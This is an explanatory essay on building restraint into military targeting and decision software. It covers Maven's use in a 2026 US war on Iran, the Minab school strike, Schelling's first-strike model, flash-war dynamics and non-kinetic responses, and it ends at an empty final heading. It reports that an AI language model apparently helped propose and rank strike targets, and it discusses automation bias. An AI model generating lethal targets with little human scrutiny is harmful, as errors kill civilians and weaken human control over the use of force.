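# Non-kinetic de-escalation and the design of restraint in military decision algorithms

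## What restraint means in a military decision system

Military decision algorithms are programs that help armed forces find objects, identify them and choose what to do about them. Some only sort incoming intelligence, while others rank targets, match weapons to them or draft plans of attack. Some weapons select and strike targets without a further human decision. Restraint in such a system means choosing a less forceful action than the system is able and permitted to take, because the situation is uncertain or the consequences are hard to reverse. Designers who want restraint have to specify which part of the program applies it and what risks it creates, since a force that holds back at the wrong moment can also lose people.

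A kinetic response, such as a missile strike or gunfire, works by physical destruction or injury. A non-kinetic response, such as jamming, a cyber operation, a warning, a sanction or a diplomatic message, works without direct physical destruction, but it can still lead to physical damage or injury. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot and navigation signal, making it crash onto whatever is below, and jamming a crewed aircraft can kill the crew. Programming a system to prefer non-kinetic responses therefore doesn't ensure that its responses are harmless, and a sensible rule would take into account an action's probable effects as well as its label.

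Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant, though the side that acts may not notice it. Deliberate escalation is intended, as when the United States and Israel opened a war on Iran with a mass air assault on 28 February 2026. Escalation is inadvertent when a side acts intentionally but does not realize that the act will escalate the conflict. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces pushed north through Korea toward the Chinese border, their commander discounted warnings from Beijing, and China entered the war. In accidental escalation, the act itself is a mistake. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A better classifier might have prevented the attack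 on the airliner, but it would not have helped in Korea, where the generals knew where their troops were going and misjudged how Beijing would react.

De-escalation, a fall in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can mean using less violence or giving something up. In October 1962 President Kennedy answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade instead of the air strike that some of his advisers wanted, which used less force and conceded nothing. Days later he pledged not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. These concessions were accommodation, which is de-escalation that gives the other side something it wants. Both moves can serve crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to. A targeting program can only hold back force, since concessions like the missiles in Turkey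 are for governments to make.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the diplomatic argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems instead analyse information or recommend actions to a human who decides. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a panel in The Hague at which Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished the two by what the software connects to. Software inside a weapon can carry a decision through to the use of force, while support software needs a person to act on its output. American commanders rely on the same distinction in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. "Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps from detecting a target to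 destroying it.

The best-documented support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the American military. It began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Operators then tried it on other jobs, and it became a targeting tool. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this drift "intention creep". They worry that legal approval of a video tool does not extend to a targeting tool. Similarly, the limits a designer sets to restrain a system in one use may not fit the next.

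A system described as "support" may therefore leave people with less control than the label suggests. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence firm Thales who sat on the same panel in The Hague, observed that people can catch errors when a machine only shows them what is on the ground. When the machine selects actions, people exercise far less judgment before an error takes effect.

### From sensor to action

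Suppose an unidentified drone is flying toward a military base. After the first radar return, the base's response goes through seven steps: detection, classification, an assessment of intent, a list of options, a recommendation, approval and execution.

Software already does much of the detection. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that more than 150 data sources feed Maven. A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Manson that AI supported the initial screening in the Iran campaign so that analysts could concentrate on verification. Detection is a poor place to build in restraint. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), drawing on an Army review, reports that on 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone that no radar had picked up hit a command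 post in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, about 20 minutes after an all-clear. Raising the alarm threshold to keep things calm would make such misses more likely. An oversensitive sensor does little harm as long as its alarms send people to shelter and prompt a second look, and do not launch anything.

Speed can also serve restraint, because a crew that learns of a missile battery in time can fly around it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

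Then the base needs to know what the object is. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Those figures are old for this field, and current versions may do better. But *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains that models still tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Restraint at this step depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A program that is right 60 percent of the time gives a commander grounds to wait if it reports 60 percent confidence, but not if it reports 95 percent.

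Engineers have some tools for building in restraint. Pavlin described mechanisms that flag when a system's output may have become unreliable. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes warning systems that look for civilians and protected symbols, such as those on humanitarian sites, and pause an engagement when they find them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* includes the idea of an automatic comparison with a public map service, which could send anomalies to a human reviewer.

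Intent is harder to determine, because no sensor measures whether a drone is attacking, spying or lost. Probasco and colleagues compare such questions to a coin flip, where an observer can learn the odds precisely from enough tosses and still be unable to predict the next one. They add that researchers have properly validated few of the tactical or operational models that are not based on physics. Officials and vendors nonetheless propose using AI to give early warning of preparations for war and to forecast combat outcomes. A restrained design would allow "unknown" as an answer and pass it on to later steps, rather than force every contact to be classified as hostile or harmless.

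The list of options may be the easiest place to build in restraint. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven finds the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including attack vectors and munitions (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By that description, the options are ways of striking. If the list holds nothing else, the most restrained choice on it is the smallest strike. For the drone, a fuller list would include radio warnings, jamming, sending people to the bunkers and tracking it for another minute. The obstacle may be a lack of demand more than the engineering. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools, so they don't get them.

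The software then recommends an action from the list. Maven can sort targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, Klare writes. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a specialist in human-machine teaming at the Dutch research organisation TNO, told the panel in The Hague that a system can present its top-scoring action or set out the pros and cons of each, and that the fuller display helps the user stay critical and catch mistakes. It also takes time to read, and there is little time in the drone case. Van Diggelen wanted machines kept out of value judgments, such as how much risk to one's own troops a mission is worth. This principle is good but hard to follow, because any ranking of options already contains such a judgment in its weights.

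Official policy leaves the approval step to humans. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement carried by DefenseScoop. It is less clear how much judgment those decisions involve when they are made quickly. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Staff will have prepared and cleared many of them beforehand, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, but it does show why people worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked at the panel whether the law of war, by requiring human judgment, limits how fast these decisions can be made. Restraint at the approval step means that the person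 deciding has time to think, a second reviewer and a real power to refuse.

At the execution stage, a weapon takes over from the support system, and restraint means being able to call off the strike. Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Air Force Times leave the final strike to a human because they consider the risk to bystanders too high. After a strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so the sequence starts again unless somebody stops it.

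### One target and a whole war

Every decision in that sequence is tactical, involving one target and a few minutes. Political choices run over days or months and concern what a state wants and what it will settle for. Tactical restraint does not produce political restraint. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to success, and that leaders had conflated speed and scale with victory. By July 2026, according to Axios's sources, Cooper was telling Washington that his list of targets in Iran had mostly run out. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and tankers still could barely use the Strait of Hormuz. The war would have looked much the same from Tehran even if the software had classified every one of those targets correctly.

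A government's ability to keep a conflict small depends in turn on its system's accuracy. However hard the government is trying, one wrong classification can kill a hundred people and leave it unable to limit the conflict.

### What is known about current use

US Central Command says it used a variety of AI tools against Iran, though neither Cooper nor his spokesman would name them. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the war was validating the approach behind Maven "in real time", with four times as many users and eight times the daily AI data consumption, and that it had shortened the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Other uses have little to do with targets. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps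 alongside Transcom operators* that embedded technologists built dozens of prototype apps with Transportation Command staff during the war.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces the spread of such systems to American command headquarters around the world. An Army corps had earlier shown that 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. That reduction in staff explains the appeal, but it also means that far fewer people are in a position to notice that something is wrong.

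The evidence is weaker for the role of language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude built in, proposed hundreds of targets for the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Manson's sources, also anonymous, told her that Claude had become central to the operations. Anthropic declined to comment in both cases. The two accounts agree, and the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use makes them plausible, but no official has described Claude's role on the record. Assaad and Dorsey also rely on press reports for Israel's Lavender and Gospel, systems that generated targets in Gaza. Those reports link the systems to greater civilian harm.

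Evidence on whether AI targeting spares civilians is limited and not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the software arrived, but that does not show the software caused the increase.

The most disputed case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's count, and over 170 people by Klare's. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so this account relies on officials who spoke anonymously. The site had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that an analyst noticed as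 early as 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system with no link to the main targeting database. That reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor titled its article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

These accounts are all compatible with a stale database entry as the root of the error, but they differ on what to call the failure to catch it. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to spot outdated intelligence. Palantir said it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, people were relying on a check that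 nobody had built. The Pentagon had also cut the teams whose work includes developing lower-risk alternatives to a strike, and no member of those teams reviewed the site. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. The function has already flagged some anomalies.

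## Crisis stability and the fear of being struck first

Software that re-examines old intelligence may prevent a strike on the wrong building, but it won't help much when a commander fires at the right target because he expects the other side to fire first. Two governments that both prefer peace can still go to war for that reason. Strategists worked out the theory in the 1950s with nuclear bombers in mind, but it applies to any weapons that are more effective when used first.

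The economist Thomas Schelling set out the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each has to consider that the other may shoot out of fear, and may be thinking the same about him, so either may fire at someone who had no wish to shoot.

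### The choice between striking and waiting

Suppose Red and Blue must each decide whether to strike or wait without seeing the other's choice. If both wait, neither loses anything. If Red strikes while Blue waits, Red loses F, which includes the damage from Blue's retaliation with its remaining weapons. Red loses M if both strike at once, and S if Blue strikes while Red waits.

Let q be the chance, as Red sees it, that Blue will strike. On average, striking costs Red qM + (1 − q)F and waiting costs qS. Striking therefore looks better when

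q > F / (S + F − M)

With F = 60, M = 80 and S = 100, the threshold is 60/80, or 0.75, so Red should wait unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 75%. Suppose faster and more accurate missiles make a first strike more effective, so that F falls to 30 and M to 65. The threshold drops to 30/65, or about 0.46. Red still prefers peace to every kind of war, but it will now attack even if it thinks the chance of being attacked is only 50%.

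The same condition can be written as odds: striking looks better when q/(1 − q) exceeds F/(S − M). F is the loss from attacking a side that would have held back. S − M is the loss from waiting for a side that attacks, or the penalty for going second. Schelling (1980) derived a ratio of the same form in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In the first example, the loss is 60 for a mistaken attack and 20 for a mistaken wait. In the second, the losses are 30 and 35, so Red loses slightly more by waiting wrongly than by attacking wrongly.

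### How fear feeds on fear

Red's q is a guess about Blue, and Blue is making the same guess about Red. Schelling tried to model how small suspicions could multiply as each side worries about the other's worry, but in his first attempt they didn't. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or accident, and let both sides know both chances. When each chance was 0.2, both sides could see that waiting was still best, so they waited. When he raised one side's chance to 0.8, the other attacked in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacked as well. With his payoffs the tipping point was 0.5, which the formula above also gives. Fear of the other side's fear added nothing to the risk of war below that point, but war was certain above it.

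A householder confronting a burglar is more likely to shoot by reflex the more frightened he is. The burglar sees the householder's hand shaking and gets more frightened too, which makes matters worse for both of them.

Schelling then showed that a calm, rational government gets into the same loop if it relies on an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. For a given amount of money, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to make the same adjustment.

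The risk of war depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that each side has a 5 percent chance of a mistaken launch in calm conditions and adds half of whatever chance it sees on the other side. Each side's chance then settles at 10 percent. If each side adds nine tenths instead, the same initial 5 percent grows to 50 percent. This exceeds the threshold of 0.46 in the second example, so a deliberate attack becomes the better choice. If each side adds more than the full amount, the chances never settle. Schelling's general condition for them to settle is that the product of the two reaction rates must be less than one.

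Both sides would be safer if their alarms were less sensitive, but they would have trouble agreeing to this because neither can see the other's setting. Schelling noted that the setting depends less on the radar than on how long people will wait to be sure. In an automated system, it may be one number in a configuration file, which operators can change in a minute and which satellite images can't show.

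### The security dilemma

Fear also grows in peacetime, through the weapons that states buy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how a state that arms to protect itself often makes others less safe, whatever it intends. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. Germany built a fleet, and British ministers believed it could only be meant for use against Britain. Jervis called this pattern the spiral model. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, summarises it as the claim that states that want only security can still drive each other into competition and bad relations.

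The dilemma is worse in some conditions than in others, and Jervis put most weight on how much a state loses if it cooperates and the other side doesn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of guessing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could wait to act until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by the time it was sure of an aggressor's intentions, so it interfered early and often.

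Crisis stability also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In 1914 the armies of Europe believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation, so they rushed to attack. At sea, submarines, mines and coastal guns protected the ports, so the same governments expected no advantage from moving first and their fleets prepared to defend.

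The generals of 1914 were wrong about the land war, where trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if they had known this, they would have run for their own trenches. The values of F, M and S in the model therefore reflect beliefs as much as facts. Software that forecasts the outcome of combat could correct a mistaken belief like the generals', or it could repeat the error as a number that looks reliable. An overoptimistic forecast lowers the estimate of F and, with it, the threshold for attack.

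### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's slope

The best-known picture of how a crisis grows is the escalation ladder, which Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). It orders actions by severity on 44 rungs, from "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war". Kahn placed thresholds between groups of rungs and expected both sides to notice when they crossed one. He used the ladder to discuss which moves were available and how far each would go, and did not think that crises climb one rung at a time.

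Planners still find the escalation ladder useful, and it suits programmers because it assigns numbers to actions. But it works as a shared guide only if both sides put the rungs in the same order, which Washington and Beijing did not do over Korea in 1950. A program that scores actions by rung uses its designer's ranking, and the adversary may rank them differently.

Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper further down. The footing is uneven, so nobody on the slope knows exactly how likely the next step is to end in a fall. On this view, states choose their level of violence and also create a risk of losing control, sometimes on purpose, because a shared danger may make the other side give way first. He described American forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off general war.

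Kahn and Jervis disagreed about how close to war a threat brings the two sides. Kahn thought ultimatums were far too dangerous because they were likely to provoke a pre-emptive strike. Jervis replied that this assumes striking first is always an advantage. Where the defence has the advantage, a threatened state does better to strengthen its defences than to attack. In the model, an ultimatum raises q, and whether that leads to a pre-emptive strike depends on the threshold.

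### What the model leaves out

In the model, each side has two choices and loses nothing by keeping the peace. In a real crisis, waiting can also do harm, such as a lost province or a blockade that tightens every week. If W is that harm, Red strikes when q exceeds (F − W)/(S − M + F − W). With W at 20, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.67 in the first example and from 0.46 to 0.22 in the second. Governments can therefore steady a crisis by reducing the harm the other side suffers by waiting, as well as by protecting their own forces. An off-ramp, an action that lets a side stop escalating on terms it can accept, reduces W. Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba did this for Moscow.

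A first-strike advantage doesn't always lead to a strike. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remain completely stable even though going first helps, and he identified four general conditions that ensure this stability. He concluded that the usual reasoning is too narrowly focused on the advantage of striking first, which is only one of several interacting factors. *F*, *M* and *S* can show whether a new weapon pushes toward or away from a first strike, but they can't show that war will follow.

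A more difficult objection is that stability at the nuclear level may permit violence at the conventional level. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the chance of a conventional war, probably because leaders avoid small wars that could turn nuclear. Schelling had similarly warned that making a threat too safe could weaken it. Restraint that reliably stops a crisis from escalating may therefore make limited aggression more tempting. This argument is serious but hard to use as a policy, because it means accepting some chance of an enormous war in return for fewer small ones, and nobody knows how much nuclear risk would be added for each small war avoided.

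Crises also differ too much for one model to cover. Some studies find that nuclear weapons have no effect on how crises end, and others find a substantial effect. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that the results depend on which cases a researcher picks, because different crises follow different logics. Nobody should build the threshold of 0.75, or any other, into a weapon as though it were a measured constant.

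### What an algorithm changes

The most obvious change is in the time available to decide. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) notes that during the Cold War, a ballistic missile's flight time of 10 to 30 minutes already created pressure to launch before the enemy's warheads landed. Slower crises gave leaders more time, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that none of the Cold War's proxy conflicts became a war between great powers partly because leaders had hours to decide and ways to talk to each other. With shorter deadlines, Red is left with whatever q its first sensor readings suggest, because it has no time to look again.

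In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes how this could spread from conventional war to nuclear forces. A government that fears losing a fast conventional war may let its commanders launch on warning, or authorise them in advance to launch if the capital is destroyed. Hurried leaders also rely more on snap judgment. But Horowitz points out that faster detection can give them more time. If software recognises a launch a minute sooner, the person deciding has another minute to think. This helps stability as long as nobody uses the extra time to respond sooner.

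The second danger is the false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. That system used no machine learning. Engineers would have to train a machine-learning detector on simulated attacks, and because real attacks are so rare, most of its alarms would be false even if it were very accurate. Automation bias could also make an officer less willing than Petrov was to doubt a warning.

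This danger depends on how much people trust the machine. Horowitz expects users to trust a new system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. He thinks the danger is greatest in the early period. He also allows that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, where it would guard against automation bias.

AI might also increase the advantage of striking first. A country's ability to retaliate depends largely on missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers, which are hard for an enemy to find. Drones could track the launchers, and seabed sensors could monitor narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. If Blue could track all of Red's launchers at once, it could strike first with little harm to itself and leave Red with almost nothing. F would fall for Blue, and Red's penalty for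 going second would rise.

Horowitz doubts that this is close. A launcher moves before the report of its position reaches a weapon, and covering the sea would take enormous numbers of sensors and better batteries. His doubts are reasonable, but they may not reassure a frightened government. A state that believes its submarines are visible has the same reason to fire early even if it is wrong.

Algorithms can also make intentions harder to read. A warning shot signals that the shooter would rather not kill. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire or recommends it. The people under fire, in turn, can't tell whether a government ordered it or a classifier made a mistake, and if they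 assume an order, their q goes up.

As Horowitz acknowledges, nobody has good evidence yet on how these effects combine. He predicts that states will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. He names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as countries that might find automation more tempting. If he is right, the governments that already feel the most pressure to fire early will adopt the riskiest systems.

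### The flash crash and the idea of a flash war

Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries are competing for speed, and that this will push people out of decisions. An armed drone that has to wait for a human order is slower than one that doesn't, and the slower one may lose. They quote Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would keep lethal decisions with people, except in areas such as cyber and electronic warfare that move faster than human reactions. Work conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate such decisions to machines. If both sides delegate, their systems will react to each other in ways that neither side could test beforehand. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft its policy on autonomous weapons, has called the possible result a "flash war".

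The term "flash war" comes from the American stock market's crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes and then mostly recovered. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writes in *Preventing a flash war* that the Dow Jones index fell more than 9 percent in five minutes, but that figure is closer to the whole day's loss at the lowest point, and prices had been falling since the morning. The Center calls high-speed trading programs the primary drivers. In their joint report that September, regulators began their account earlier, with one large investor's automated order to sell some $4 billion of stock-index futures. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and began passing them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

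In a military version, Blue's air defences might release interceptors in proportion to the number of approaching objects, while Red's drones send out decoys whenever they detect an interceptor. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they could empty both sides' magazines over a stray drone before anyone has found out who owned it. The crash also gives little reason to think that human control would solve the problem. The Center notes that human investors sold too when they saw prices dropping, which made the fall worse.

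The comparison is weaker on how such an event ends. Futures trading in Chicago stopped automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. An exchange can halt trading because every trader has to use it, but no authority has the power to halt two opposing armies, and the loss of a ship can't be reversed. Low prices also attract buyers, which tends to correct them, while casualties give the other side a reason to hit back.

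Physical limits slow wars in ways that they don't slow markets. Missiles need minutes to arrive, ships need hours or days, and launchers run out of ammunition. An exchange between machines can move too fast for commanders only where the machines' decisions, rather than the movement of the weapons, set the pace. This is true of cyber operations, jamming, missile defence and drones at close range, but not of an invasion. A burst of fire between two patrols would probably end with wreckage, and the two governments would then decide how to respond, possibly badly. Proponents of uncrewed weapons also argue that losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics of conflict escalation* reports this argument alongside the opposite view.

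The Center proposes circuit breakers for the battlefield. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the types of weapon in use. When that measure rose too fast, every side's systems would pause offensive action but continue surveillance. The Center admits that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying under the limit. A pause that only one side observes also leaves a gap in that side's defences. A military can still put a breaker on its own systems if it can tolerate the pause.

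### When restraint makes a crisis safer

Whether a side can safely pause depends mostly on what it would have left after an attack. Schelling argued that a balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by going first. By his count, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. He also showed that more weapons can make a country safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country owns 200, the attacker needs a little over 200 to bring it below 100. If the country owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Schelling called this example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, and it ignores their cost, but it does show that fewer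 weapons are not automatically safer.

Hermann, writing on US-Soviet relations, reported that specialists generally agreed stability would improve if both countries could trust their command systems, as well as their weapons, to survive an attack. A leader who expects to lose contact with his forces in the first minutes of an attack has to decide before then whether to use them.

Better warning also helps, though less reliably. A system that catches more attacks without raising more false alarms gives everyone more time. But Schelling found that some technical improvements make catching the last few attacks so attractive that a government accepts more false alarms than before. He also suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since the rival's false alarms would harm the richer side.

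We can put these points back into the model to find what a restrained system has to do. Suppose Blue owns the system and we look at it from Red's point of view.

| What Red faces | F | M | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 60 | 80 | 100 | 0.75 |
| A larger first-strike advantage | 30 | 65 | 100 | 0.46 |
| The same, but Blue has visibly given up most of its capacity for surprise | 30 | 65 | 75 | 0.75 |
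| The first example, but Blue's system holds back even after a confirmed attack | 15 | 80 | 100 | 0.43 |

In the third row, Blue's restraint reduces what Red would lose by waiting, so Red can be patient again. In the fourth row, restraint has the opposite effect. Red has learned that an attack will bring little retaliation, so F drops and the threshold drops with it. If F fell to zero, Red would have nothing to lose by attacking, however peaceful it believed Blue to be. A restrained system therefore has to lower Red's fear of attack without making an attack on Blue more attractive. DefenceTalk's *Long Range Strike* reports that RAND analysts reached a similar conclusion about bombers and missiles, which they said should deter without suggesting that an attack is imminent and should not be open to surprise attack themselves.

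Restraint can benefit a country even when it does not make the other side less dangerous. In one of Schelling's cases, a side faces a rival with a 0.6 chance of attacking irrationally. The side's threshold for attacking is 0.5, so it attacks, and the rival, foreseeing this, attacks as well. If the side could not achieve surprise, its threshold would be 0.67. It would wait, the rival would know that, and both would be better off. Schelling concluded that a country may gain by reducing its own capacity for surprise where the other side can see it.

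The argument that restraint invites exploitation is strongest when an adversary can learn the rule. If Red knows that Blue's system will not fire until it is 95 percent sure, Red can send unmarked drones, jam a radar for ten minutes at a time and take what it wants in pieces too small or ambiguous to trigger a response. Schelling made the same point about governments, whose threats are unconvincing when the aggression comes "in moderate bites". Hiding the rule would make it harder to exploit but would also reassure Red less. Hidden restraint still makes a mistaken launch less likely, but to lower Red's q, Blue has to make its restraint visible and believable.

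Even visible restraint may not prove good intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every kind of state builds defences, so building them reveals nothing about motives. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to prove its intentions. This qualifies Jervis's hope that defensive weapons would let states escape the security dilemma. The problem matters less in a crisis that lasts an hour, because Red doesn't need to trust Blue's motives if it can see that Blue has no means of launching a surprise attack that day.

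The most useful conclusion for a designer is that restraint belongs before the facts are clear, when holding back avoids a mistaken attack, while the reply to a confirmed attack should stay dependable. This works only if Blue can absorb a first strike. The base with the unidentified drone overhead can track it for another minute if its people are in bunkers and it has a second radar. In the model, such protection lowers Blue's S. A fall from 100 to 90 raises Blue's threshold from 0.75 to 0.86, and bunkers give Red no reason to worry. Too much protection, however, would give Red good reason to fear Blue, because a Blue that could withstand any retaliation with little harm would have a very low F.

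## Non-kinetic responses and whether they calm a crisis

Operators at a base that can safely wait will still want to respond to a drone overhead. They could radio a warning, jam the drone's control link or dazzle its camera, and their government could protest, impose sanctions or disrupt a computer network. These acts are all meant to get a result without killing anyone. Whether they calm the crisis depends largely on how the drone's owner interprets them, and a frightened government may take a jammed radar or a hacked network for the start of an attack.

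### The options short of destruction

A radio warning takes seconds, and the speaker can correct or withdraw it immediately. It leaves little doubt if it reaches someone who understands it. But a drone has nobody on board, so the warning has to reach its operator, who may be hundreds of kilometres away and whom the base may be unable to identify. Governments can give some warnings before a crisis begins. The Stimson Center (2025) recommends that states announce which actors, actions and thresholds concern them in cyberspace, so that rivals are less likely to cross a threshold by mistake.

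Bluffing with words is easy, so governments sometimes send a "costly signal", giving something up to prove that they mean what they say. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) interprets the Trump administration's publicity about its own hacking this way. Such a signal shows that the sender is serious, but not that it wants peace, and a rival may find it frightening.

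A jammer drowns out a receiver by transmitting noise on the same frequency. It works within seconds and stops when the operator switches it off, but it can cause lasting damage if it makes a drone crash. The receiver's operators notice at once that they have lost their signal, but they may not know whether the cause is a jammer or a fault, or who is responsible. In July 2019, according to American officials, Marines aboard the warship *Boxer* used a jammer to bring down an Iranian drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran denied losing one. Jamming a radar is more alarming than jamming a drone, because air forces do it to clear a path for bombers, as the American-led coalition did over Iraq in January 1991.

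Cyber operations are usually slow because hackers can spend months getting into a network before they issue the final command, which may take only a second. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, point out that a government may not have a retaliatory operation ready when it wants one. Some effects are reversible, such as blocking access to a server for an hour, but wiping a database that has no backup is permanent. The target may not notice the operation, or may blame a software fault.

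NATO uses the term "intermediate force capabilities" for devices that fall between verbal warnings and lethal fire, including loudspeakers that can cause pain, dazzling lasers, water cannon and beams that heat the skin. They act in seconds, most of their effects wear off quickly, and the target can see who is responsible. But they only work at short range and can still injure people. The Chinese coast guard has used lasers and water cannon against Philippine vessels in the South China Sea, and in March 2024 its water cannon injured several Filipino sailors. The Philippines did not respond with gunfire, but the confrontations continued, and that May President Marcos said that the deliberate killing of a Filipino would come close to an act of war. Intermediate force kept the violence low there, but it also let China keep up pressure on the Philippines.

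A government can announce sanctions in a day, but they often take months to hurt their target. It can lift them easily if its domestic politics allow, and no one would mistake them for a missile attack. Sanctions can still help cause a war. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off most of its oil, and Japan attacked in December, before its reserves ran down. In the first-strike model, the sanctions made waiting worse for Japan.

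Diplomatic measures range from a formal protest to the expulsion of an ambassador, and a government can reverse most of them. They are too slow to deal with a drone four minutes from a base, but a government can use them afterward to explain how the base responded. Borghard and Schneider argue that hotlines, diplomacy and even large weapons systems are often better signals than cyber operations.

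### Experiments on cyber off-ramps

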